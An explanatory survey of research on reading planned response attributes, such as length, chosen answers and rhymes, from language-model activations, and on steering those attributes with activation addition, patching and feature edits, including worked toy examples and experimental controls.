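# Steering language models through internal representations of planned response attributes

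## What is a planned attribute of a response?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots repeat this computation to produce answers, essays and stories. Researchers have found that the numbers inside a model, just before it writes anything, carry information about the coming response, such as roughly how long it will be, which animal will appear in a story, or whether the answer to an exam question will be right. This information is present even though the procedure doesn't require the model to settle an answer's length or a story's ending in advance.

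A *planned attribute* is a property of a response that a researcher can read from the model's internal numbers before the response shows it. A property can meet this definition even if the model does not use the information. Steering means changing the internal numbers to get a different response, so there is a plan to edit only if those numbers affect what the model writes.

### Tokens, layers and activations

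Language models process text as *tokens*, which are short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. The model takes a prompt and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until the software picks a special token that ends the response. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt leads to the same response. Under *sampling*, it picks at random, favoring tokens with higher scores.

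A language model processes text through a stack of *layers*. A fairly small model such as Llama-3-8B has 32. The model first turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then computes another list for each token position and adds it to the one already there. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and the list of numbers at one layer for one token is an *activation*. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network), which transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into scores for the next token.

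The activations at the last token of the prompt produce the first token of the response. They remain available through attention as the model generates the rest, even a hundred tokens later, so an early representation of the final answer could shape the response. But the model can also attend to any other token in the prompt, so it may not need a stored plan. It can work out the answer from the question when it reaches that point in the response.

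To find out what an activation contains, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression separate from the model, and leave the model itself unchanged. For response length, a researcher records the activation at the end of many prompts and the length of each response, then fits the probe to predict length from the activation. If the probe also predicts well on prompts not used to fit it, the activations carry information about length.

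### Predicting the response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, applied this method to whole responses. Let *x* be a prompt and *y* the model's response. An *attribute rule* *g* turns the finished response into a number or a category; for length, *g(y)* is the number of tokens in *y*. The probe predicts *g(y)* using only an activation from the end of *x*. Where it does clearly better than guessing, Dong and colleagues conclude that the model exhibits "response planning".

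They ran each prompt through the model, stored the activations of all layers, generated a response by greedy decoding and applied *g* to it. Their probes are neural networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. They trained on 60% of the examples and kept 20% each for validation and testing. They report test scores for the best combination of layer and probe size, averaged over three random seeds.

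Dong and colleagues required each attribute to be global, meaning that the first token of the response does not determine it. They chose six attributes in three groups: structure (length and reasoning steps), content (the story character and the multiple-choice answer) and behavior ("answer confidence" and factual consistency).

| Attribute | What the model has to write | What the probe predicts | Datasets |
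|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | A reply to an ordinary instruction | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | A numbered solution to a mathematics problem | Number of steps, up to 8 | GSM8K, MATH |
| Story character | A sentence that continues a story and introduces an animal | Which of the model's four most frequent animals appears | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | A short explanation, then one of the options | The option | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
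| Answer confidence | An analysis of a difficult question, then an option | Whether the option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual consistency | A comment on a statement, then a verdict | Whether the verdict fits the truth | CREAK, FEVER |

"Answer confidence" is a misleading name, because the label measures correctness. It is 1 if the chosen option matches the answer key and 0 if it does not, regardless of how sure the model sounds. A probe for this attribute predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and it may do so largely by detecting how hard the question is. Factual consistency also measures correctness, in this case whether a statement is true. Both labels depend on an answer key outside the text, so neither is strictly a function of *y*, and it would be odd to say the model planned a wrong answer.

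The main experiments cover four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the chat versions of Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B) and the base model behind each, which has not been trained to follow instructions. For length and reasoning steps, the scores below are Spearman rank correlations. A score of 1 means the probe ranks the responses correctly, for example from shortest to longest, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the true one. The transfer columns show results for probes that Dong and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, from UltraChat to AlpacaEval for length and from GSM8K to MATH for steps.

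| | Chat models, same dataset | Chat models, transfer | Base models, same dataset | Base models, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.80–0.85 | 0.47–0.64 | 0.41–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Reasoning steps | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.66 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.50–0.66 |

Length scores are high for the chat models and hold up moderately well on unfamiliar prompts. Dong and colleagues infer that structure attributes need fine-tuning to become strong. The length scores strongly support this, but the scores for reasoning steps hardly do. On reasoning steps, Qwen2-7B scores 0.84 as a base model and 0.82 as a chat model, and in the transfer test every base model equals or beats its chat version.

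The other four attributes are categories, and Dong and colleagues score them by F1, which is equivalent to accuracy in their balanced data. Guessing would give an F1 of about 0.25 for the four animals, 0.2 for the five answer options and 0.5 for the two attributes that concern correctness. The probes beat these baselines in both chat and base models, and still beat them in transfer.

These results may not all come from the prompt alone. Dong and colleagues used activations from the end of the prompt, but also from responses they had cut off at random, some tokens before the revealing word. They assigned each response and its shortened versions to the same split, so the test sets seem to contain both kinds of activations. If so, the main scores average over predictions made before the response began and predictions made partway through it.

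### Where the information sits, and when

Small probes are enough, since performance stops improving at about 8 hidden units for the behavior attributes, 16 for structure and 32 for content. This suggests that the information is fairly accessible in the activations. Probes for length and reasoning steps perform poorly on early layers, best on middle layers and somewhat worse again towards the end. The story character and the multiple-choice answer become most readable in later layers, in some models quite suddenly. Correctness is about equally readable in all but the first few layers, which would fit the suspicion that the probe responds to the difficulty of the question, a property of the input.

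Dong and colleagues repeated the length and animal tests on chat models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each model family, larger models gave better predictions. This pattern did not hold across families, so architecture or training must matter too.

Dong and colleagues also tracked two attributes, the animal and the correctness of the answer, over the course of a response. Prediction accuracy starts high, falls in the middle and recovers towards the end. They read this as three phases in which the model outlines the response, attends to local wording, and returns to the overall plan near the end. A simpler explanation for the recovery, which they partly give themselves, is that the text already written by then makes the outcome easier to predict. The information that fades from the current position during the dip is not necessarily lost to the model, since attention can still retrieve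 it from earlier tokens.

The models predict their own responses poorly when asked directly. In separate runs, Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their answer in tokens or name the animal they would write about. Base models did about as well as random guessing or worse. Chat models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the coming response than they can report. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, though, because each probe was trained on correct answers, while the chat models had only the instruction to estimate.

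### Information that a probe can decode and information that a model uses

Dong and colleagues saw that a probe might succeed by a shortcut. If a prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer in either French or English, a probe that only detects the language can tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" without any access to a planned answer. To keep the next token from revealing the attribute, they had the model write an explanation before its choice and discarded responses in which the animal or the option came right at the start. This is less effective against clues in the prompt. A duck is more likely than a cat in a story that opens beside a pond, and a probe can learn that regularity whether or not the model has chosen an animal yet.

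The difficulty is greater under greedy decoding, which makes the response, and therefore every attribute of it, a fixed function of the prompt. Activations that preserve enough of the prompt must then contain, in some form, the information needed to predict *g(y)*. It is still informative if a small probe can extract *g(y)*, because a small probe cannot redo much of the model's computation. But the model may not use a quantity even when it is easy to extract.

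A probe can predict a later output that the model has not planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates this with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 4, its activations encode the 4, and a probe could use that to predict the number ten places later, which is always 20 more. The probe would always be right, but the model has planned nothing, because it only adds two to the last number at each step and need not represent 24 until it has written 22. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction for stories, where decodable information about later events may reflect anticipation or may simply be useful for the current prediction.

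Hanna and Ameisen therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if it represents a later word or concept and that representation has two effects. It must cause the model to produce the word or concept (*forward planning*), and it must cause the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits (*backward planning*). A probe score doesn't show that a representation has either effect.

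In an appendix, they tested the animal result causally. They took the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories from TinyStories, had each model continue with a sentence that introduces an animal, and kept the continuations that introduced one of the four most common animals, typically 600 or more. Probes on the last prompt token reproduced the original finding for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models Dong and colleagues used, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. For the Qwen3 models, F1 scores were near 0.6 for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions and below 0.5 for the others.

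They then used *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Suppose the model mentions a fox after the first prompt and a rabbit after the second. Hanna and Ameisen ran the first prompt but replaced the activations at its last token, in all layers, with those from the second. The first word of the continuation therefore had to match the second prompt's, and attention from later positions to the patched position used the second prompt's values. If the information the probe had read at that position determined the animal, the continuation should have mentioned a rabbit.

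In every model Hanna and Ameisen patched (all of the above except the largest Qwen3), the animal switched to that of the second prompt in fewer than 10% of cases, and changed at all in fewer than 30%. They add that the sentences show little sign of preparation. In one, a "small, curious" fox runs into a garage, a description that could fit many other animals.

This is strong evidence that the last prompt token does not hold the decision about the animal, but weaker evidence against early planning in general. The patch left the rest of the first prompt unchanged, including the story's opening sentence, and one of those positions could hold a representation of the animal. Hanna and Ameisen concede that several features may be involved, and that a strong effect would then require changing all of them. They also note that the patch worked better in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only model that Dong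 and colleagues also tested, than in the Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen tested one of the six attributes, and others, such as length or the choice of an answer, could behave differently.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a gap between decoding and use in rhyming verse, similar to the one for animals in stories. In most models, the coming rhyme can be decoded at a position that has almost no effect on it. However accurate a probe is, it cannot show that the model uses the information it decodes. A probe compares activations from different prompts, and the prompts that lead to long answers differ from those that lead to short ones in topic, wording and difficulty. The prompt influences both the activation and the response, so the two will correlate even if the activation contributes nothing. An intervention holds the prompt fixed and changes only the activation. If the response then changes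 in the predicted direction, something at that place in the model affects the attribute. Dong and colleagues left such experiments to future work.

The effect an experimenter finds also depends on what they measure after the intervention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that mention candidate answers while reasoning in writing. In an exploratory test, researchers swapped the model's entire internal state just before such a mention. The swap often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention.

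## How is an internal representation changed to steer the output?

A researcher steers a model by changing numbers in the residual stream at some layer and letting the remaining layers continue from the changed values. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. The most common change is to add a vector, a list of numbers as long as the activation.

A toy example, with only three numbers in each activation, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model answers questions with some written reasoning and then "yes" or "no", and a researcher records the activation at the last token of each prompt. The average is (2, 0, 1) for prompts that lead to "yes" and (0, 2, 1) for prompts that lead to "no". Subtracting one from the other gives a steering vector, the *difference in means*:

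v = (2, 0, 1) − (0, 2, 1) = (2, −2, 0)

The dot product h·v, which multiplies matching entries and sums the results, measures how far an activation h lies towards "yes". The "yes" average scores 4, the "no" average scores −4, and the point halfway between them, (1, 1, 1), scores 0. Now take a new prompt with the activation h = (0.5, 1.5, 1). Its score is 1 − 3 + 0 = −2, so a probe built on this score would predict "no". To steer towards "yes", the researcher multiplies v by a steering strength α and adds the result to h:

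h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, the edited activation is (0.5, 1.5, 1) + (1, −1, 0) = (1.5, 0.5, 1), which scores +2. The arithmetic guarantees that the probe now predicts "yes", but the model's answer changes only if its later layers use this direction.

### Where the steering vector comes from

Some earlier methods found a steering vector by optimization, adjusting it until the model produced the desired text. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead computed one from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each prompt, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second set from the first. They then scaled the difference and added it to the activations at the start of a user's prompt, a method they called *activation addition*. With this vector, GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion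 parameters, continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector from "Love" alone didn't work. The activations for "Love" also contain much that is unrelated to love, and subtracting those for a second prompt removes part of it.

One pair still leaves a lot of noise, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues (2024), after the first author's name in the published version.) Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behavior, such as flattering the user, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. For n pairs, the vector is

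v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

where a(…) is the activation at the letter. The question is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so most of what concerns its topic and wording cancels out.

In both methods, the text already shows the attribute, through the word "Love" or the answer letter, when the researcher records the activation. A vector for a planned attribute has to come from an earlier point. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the activation at the colon. They then let the model reason and answer, sorted the prompts by its eventual answer, and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average, as in the toy example. Unlike matched pairs, the two groups contain different questions, so v may include anything else that distinguishes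 those questions, a weakness that probes share.

A researcher can also use the weights of a trained linear probe as v. The probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. However, training optimizes w only to separate the classes. In the toy example, w = (1, 0, 0) separates the two averages because the first number is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Adding twice this w to h gives (2.5, 1.5, 1). The first two numbers now sum to 4, whereas they sum to 2 in h and in both averages, so the new activation is unlike any in the data. The difference in means avoids this problem in the example because it points from one class average to the other.

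In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used a third source, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. From the top 150 directions, Srivastav kept the one that best separated sentences in two languages.

Heyman and Vandeputte note in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that most well-known methods still use the formula h + αv, with the same α at every token they edit. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists some methods that depart from this formula, including ones that transform an activation without changing its magnitude and ones that remove a direction associated with unwanted behavior.

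Heyman and Vandeputte's own departure is to set the strength separately for each token. They started from the effect of an ordinary instruction in the prompt. For the same response tokens, they computed the activations with the instruction and without it and took the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations of some tokens strongly and barely touched others, so a fixed α is a poor imitation of what prompting does. They replaced it with

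h′ = h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

and trained w, b and v to reproduce the effect of the instruction. If w were (0, 0, 1) and b were −0.5, the toy activation would get λ = 0.5, and a token whose third number was 0 would get no push at all. On their benchmarks this steered better than existing methods with a fixed strength. Those benchmarks cover general traits of the text, though, and a planned attribute may not need the same pattern of strengths.

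### Operations other than addition

The table shows each operation applied to h = (0.5, 1.5, 1). In the patching row, the activation from the other run is (1.8, 0.3, 4). In the next row, f is how active a feature is and d is its direction.

| Operation | Formula | Edited activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector (α = 0.5) | h′ = h + αv | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | +2 |
| Remove a direction | h′ = h − (h·v / v·v)v | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
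| Patch in another run's activation | h′ = h(other run) | (1.8, 0.3, 4) | +3 |
| Multiply a feature (m = −1) | h′ = h + (m − 1)fd | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | +2 |
| Rescale one hidden unit (s = 4) | h′ⱼ = s·hⱼ | (2, 1.5, 1) | +1 |

To remove a direction v from a representation h, subtract the projection of h onto v, which is the part of h that lies along v. If h·v = −2 and v·v = 8, the projection is −0.25v, so subtracting it adds 0.25v to h. Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it to produce the attribute, while adding a vector tests whether more of that direction is enough to produce it.

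A score of 0 is neutral in the example only because it lies halfway between the classes. If the averages were (5, 0, 1) and (3, 2, 1), v would be the same but the averages would score 10 and 2. Removing v would then give every activation a score of 0, which is further towards "no" than the average "no" activation. Srivastav guards against this by measuring from the mean activation μ. The formula becomes h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1.

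The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. When Srivastav removed the language direction from the early or middle layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, the share of Chinese characters in its answers to Chinese prompts stayed at the normal 0.89. Removing it at the last of the 24 layers cut the share to 0.18. He concludes that the model selects its output language late. But later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream after an early removal, so the lack of an effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the direction at that layer.

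**Patching.** Activation patching, which Hanna and Ameisen used to test the planned animal, replaces an activation with one the model computed on another prompt, so it needs no steering vector. But the patch also carries over whatever else that activation encodes about the other prompt. In the table, the third number changes from 1 to 4, and if that number encodes the topic, the patch has changed the topic as well as the answer. Patching is therefore a good way to test whether a position matters, but a poor way to identify which information there matters.

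Researchers can steer the output by multiplying the activity of a feature. They first train a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppose this network finds that h = (1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1, 0), where the last part is a "no" feature with direction d = (−1, 1, 0) and activity f = 0.5. Multiplying f by 0 deletes the feature and gives (1, 1, 1). Multiplying it by −1 reverses the feature and gives (1.5, 0.5, 1), while multiplying it by 3 strengthens the feature and gives (−0.5, 2.5, 1). The size of the edit depends on how active the feature already is, so multiplication does nothing when f is 0. To introduce an inactive feature, a researcher has to add its direction to h.

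*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues edited Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing the features for a planned rhyme and injecting a direction for a different word. Maar and colleagues preferred a difference in means, partly because training the second network takes days on an expensive processor, even for a modest-sized model.

**Rescaling hidden units.** A hidden unit is one entry in the list of numbers. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports fitting a separate regression to each of 5,120 units in an early attention layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat. The researchers multiplied the units most closely tied to length by a scaling factor, and the output length changed with the factor. This can work only if a few units carry much of the attribute, which isn't always the case. Turner and colleagues took a vector that makes GPT-2-XL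 talk about weddings and added only its first entries, gradually increasing the number to all 1,600. Wedding words increased fairly smoothly for most prompts, which suggests that the direction was spread over many units.

### Strength

A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For h this is √3.5, or about 1.87, and for the added vector 0.5v it is about 1.41. The edit is therefore 76% as large as the activation it changes. Srivastav reports this ratio, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, as a measure of dose for his edits.

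The size of α matters because each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before using it, so only the proportions between the entries count. With α = 5, h becomes (10.5, −8.5, 1). The third entry is still 1, but it has fallen from 53% of the activation's length to 7%. Whatever it encodes is almost lost to the later layers, even though v is zero at that entry.

Edits in real models can be much larger than the activations they change. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL by adding the difference between its activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at a strength of 10. The added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it joined. They estimate that it made up about 90% of the result after rescaling, so such an edit is hardly a small correction to a plan that otherwise stays in place. They found it striking that the model still wrote coherent text.

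The same α can change activations by different amounts, because steering vectors differ in length. Cox and colleagues used values up to 20 and Srivastav up to 30, while Panickssery and colleagues mostly used values between −2 and 2. For a difference in means, α = 1 is a natural unit because it moves the average "no" activation exactly onto the average "yes" activation. An activation that starts closer to "yes" overshoots that average. For example, the toy h would land on (2.5, −0.5, 1), which scores 6, while the "yes" average scores 4. Maar and colleagues nevertheless found that 1.5 or 2 gave more consistent effects than 1, and they suspect that the extra size makes up for errors in the estimated direction.

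Steering too strongly degrades the text. Panickssery and colleagues found that quality fell at higher strengths, according to both human readers and GPT-4, so they limited the range. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, models failed more often to give an answer in the required format as steering grew stronger. The researchers dropped any setting that left fewer than 20 usable responses, so the results at high strengths cover only responses that still gave an answer in that format.

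### Layer and token position

In early layers, the model may not yet have computed the attribute in the form that v represents, while a change near the end leaves few layers to act on it. Researchers usually try all layers and keep the best one. Panickssery and colleagues did this with α = 1 and α = −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model, for all seven behaviors. They apparently chose the layer on the same 50 questions per behavior that they used to report the effects. This would normally make the effects look larger than they are, but the agreement between behaviors makes a lucky choice unlikely.

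The best layer to change depends on the attribute being steered. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL and their conspiracy vector at layer 23. Srivastav could switch Qwen from English to Chinese most cleanly at layers 17 to 23, and from English to Spanish most cleanly at both those layers and layers 5 to 7. Cox and colleagues chose the layer where their probe predicted the answer best. This avoids using steering results to choose the layer, but the layer where information is easiest to read may not be the one where it has the most influence.

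What an experiment can show about planning depends on which token positions are steered. Suppose the toy model writes 60 tokens of reasoning and then its answer. Cox and colleagues add αv at every token after the prompt, including those where the answer appears. This adds the "yes" direction directly to the activation that produces the answer, which could change the answer even if the model had not determined it before the reasoning began.

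Maar and colleagues instead edit the activation at a single token of the prompt, such as the last word of a line of verse or the question mark at the end of a question. They don't edit the activation that later produces the rhyme or the answer, so it can change only through attention to the edited token or the tokens in between. If the rhyme or answer changes in the intended direction, information at the edited token has influenced a word several tokens later, as a plan would.

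The edit can still affect the answer indirectly, by changing the words that come before it. If the edited token is the last one in the prompt, the edit can directly change the first word of the response, and a different first word may lead to a different ending without any stored plan. A researcher can check this by feeding the model the unsteered response up to the answer, with the edit still applied to the prompt, and measuring whether "yes" has become more likely. The wording is then the same in both runs, and only the activations differ.

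A single-token edit that fails is harder to interpret, because other positions may hold the same information, as with the patched animals. Editing every generated token is more likely to have an effect, but that effect is weaker evidence of where the model normally gets its answer. Srivastav compares editing only the prompt, only the generated tokens, and both.

Turner and colleagues also found that adding a vector at later prompt positions steered GPT-2-XL more strongly, but adding it at the last position reliably made the model's output ungrammatical. The last prompt token is also where a plan for the response would be easiest to look for.

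### Controls

A large enough disturbance of any kind will change what a model writes. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a *norm-matched control*, a vector of the same length that points in a different direction. In the toy example, r = (2, 2, 0) is as long as v and orthogonal to it (r·v = 0). Adding 0.5r gives (1.5, 2.5, 1), whose score is still −2. If r flips as many answers as v does, the size of the edit is causing the flips. Cox and colleagues drew a new orthogonal vector for each question. Srivastav used random vectors, which are almost orthogonal to v anyway in a space of 2,048 dimensions. At one layer and strength, his language vector produced text that was 99% Chinese, compared with 3% for random vectors of the same length.

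The comparison must be made separately at each steering strength. A model that can no longer reason may guess, and guessing on a yes-or-no question changes about half of the answers. Cox and colleagues' control vectors leveled off near that rate, so a 50% flip rate at high strength would not be evidence that v represents the answer.

A random vector is also a fairly weak control, because most random directions don't represent anything meaningful in the model. Turner and colleagues found that a random vector changed GPT-2-XL's next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did, yet had little visible effect on the text at low strength. They report that a vector built from a string of random letters, rescaled to a comparable length, did disrupt the text. A stricter control would be a vector made in the same way as v, but from two groups of prompts that differ in something irrelevant to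 the answer.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether adding a vector is just equivalent to inserting a word into the prompt. They took the difference between the representations of "Anger" and "Calm" before the first layer, where they encode little more than the words themselves, and added it at layer 20. This hardly made the completions angrier. The usual vector, taken from layer 20, did make them angrier, so the layers in between must have contributed something that the words alone lack.

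Experiments that edit every generated token need another control, in which the edit stops before the answer. In Cox and colleagues' setup, the model ends its reasoning with "The best answer is:", so a researcher could add αv only until this phrase begins. If the steered answer still appears, the cause can't be that the edit directly raised the answer token's probability. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of their effect may come from such a direct increase, and they leave this test to future work.

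The edit could still affect the answer in two ways. The model can attend to the edited activations of the reasoning tokens, and it can follow the reasoning as written. To separate these effects, a researcher can give the steered reasoning as plain text to an unedited copy of the model. If the copy also reaches the steered answer, the written words are enough to explain it. If the copy gives the original answer, the edited activations must have contributed something that is not in the words.

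An added vector stays in the residual stream, where it can affect the final scores both directly and by changing what the later layers compute. The last control isolates the direct effect. The researcher runs the model without the edit, records the outputs of all later layers or the activity of their features, and *freezes* them at these values while running the model again with the edit.

Suppose the toy model computes the score of "yes" from the first entry of the final activation and the score of "no" from the second. Ignoring the final rescaling, adding 0.5v = (1, −1, 0) directly raises "yes" by 1 and lowers "no" by 1, which shifts the gap by 2. If the gap shifts by 6 in the normal steered run, the other 4 come from later layers that responded to the edit. If it shifts by only 2, the vector has just made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, and there is no evidence that the model treated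 it as a plan.

An edit to an earlier prompt token has no direct effect on the answer, because only attention can move information from one position to another. Freezing is most useful when the edit is at the position about to produce the word. Its drawback is that it combines an edited activation with layer outputs from an unedited run, a mixture the model would never produce by itself.

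## Does steering a planned word change the words that lead up to it?

A poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" can prepare for the word earlier in the line, perhaps by comparing something to an animal. If a language model does something similar, swapping the planned word inside the model should change the line well before its last word. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

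Anthropic presents the experiment with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" that were active at the *newline*, the token that ends the first line, before the model had started writing the second. When they suppressed these features, the model ended the second line on a different rhyme much more often. In one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", the comparison that had led up to "rabbit" was also gone.

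The researchers also injected words that did not follow from the first line. They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" make "green" a natural ending. Some lines led up to the injected word less naturally, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

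The 70% result is good evidence of forward planning because the edit is at the newline, several tokens before the word it changes. The evidence for backward planning is weaker because it is mostly individual lines that a reader can inspect. Maar and colleagues describe it as a small number of persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues therefore moved the experiment to 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten *rhyme families*, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute difference-in-means vectors between pairs of families, at either the last word or the newline. They then added a vector with a strength of 1.5 at that one token in each of the remaining 20 lines, and sampled 50 continuations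 per line.

One of their examples comes from Google's Gemma2 9B. Without steering, the model completed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, and "bathed in a golden" suits "light" much better than "sing".

In most models, steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended with the original one. The steered rate was much lower only in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were two of the weakest models at rhyming. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhyme families, which probably inflated the results somewhat.

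Maar and colleagues measured backward planning by testing whether the words leading up to a rhyme make that rhyme more likely. For example, a model wrote the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They deleted "trick" and the first line, then had the same model fill in the last word again. It no longer had a rhyme to match, so if it still chose an "-ick" word more often than chance, the remaining words must make that sound more likely. They estimated chance from how often the model produced words from the other rhyme families.

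All 23 models beat chance on their unsteered lines. On steered lines, the new rhyme reappeared at close to the same rate. Steering had therefore changed the earlier words in a way that favored the new ending, which would not have happened if it had affected only the last word.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more skeptical conclusion with the Qwen-3 models. They took their features from *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs. Qwen-3 represents the sound "-ayed" with two features, one for the vowel and one for the final consonant. For each couplet, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of a randomly chosen couplet at 7 times their normal activity.

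Qwen-3 14B then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with only about 60% for correct rhymes without steering. If a shared vowel counts as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page", the figures rise to about 60% with steering and 80% without. The rule for finding rhyme features missed some of them, so parts of the original rhyme may have survived the edit. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

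Steering changed the intermediate words too. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than lines resampled without steering. But the new wording may not suit the new rhyme any better than the old, so Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme.

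If the words "bathed in a golden" prepare for "light", a model steered towards "-ight" should produce that rhyme more easily after them than after "where true joy will". Qwen-3 rhymed about equally well with either wording. When Hanna and Ameisen turned the steering off but kept the steered wording, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. It did so almost always with the original wording, but the comparison is unfair because they had kept only couplets in which the model had rhymed successfully with that wording.

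The features active during these couplets suggest a reason. Qwen-3 starts the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. A few tokens before the end, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line. The rhyme sound enters the second line only then, which leaves the model just a few words in which to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the end-of-line features early in the line, and all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features cut rhyming accuracy to below 20%, again in all but the smallest model, without making the text less fluent.

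### The location of the rhyme

A late lookup also makes it unclear whether an edit to the first line changes a plan or only the cue for the rhyme. If a model stores no plan and looks back at the word "wing" whenever it needs a rhyme, steering the activation at "wing" towards "-ight" has much the same effect as replacing the word in the prompt. The second line will rhyme with "light", and its wording may well fit "light", even though the model has no stored plan.

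The newline allows a better test because it has no sound of its own. If an edit there changes the rhyme, the model must normally have copied the sound to that position before the second line begins and read it from there later. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, typically in the lower layers. At the newline, the effect was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in the middle layers.

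In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found the same division by activation patching. They used five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples of each. The first lines in a pair end in different words, such as "silent doom" and "silent dread". Ma and Rui patched activations from one prompt into the other, at either that last word or the newline. A successful patch made the model finish the "doom" couplet with "heard a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread".

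The table shows how often the completion rhymed with the other prompt when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models that could be redirected at the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed that the information moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62. In the early layers, the patch works at the last word and not at the newline. This later reverses, and the newline patch reaches its best rate of 0.63 at layer 33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.78. The interval is wide because the rate ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across the five pairs. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word remains the effective position in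 every layer.

Replacing the activation at the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme, so disturbing the activation does not by itself explain the effect. Ma and Rui also repeated the comparison with difference-in-means vectors and a larger set of test lines. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the newline produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of completions across layers 30 to 40, while steering the other two large models there again had little effect.

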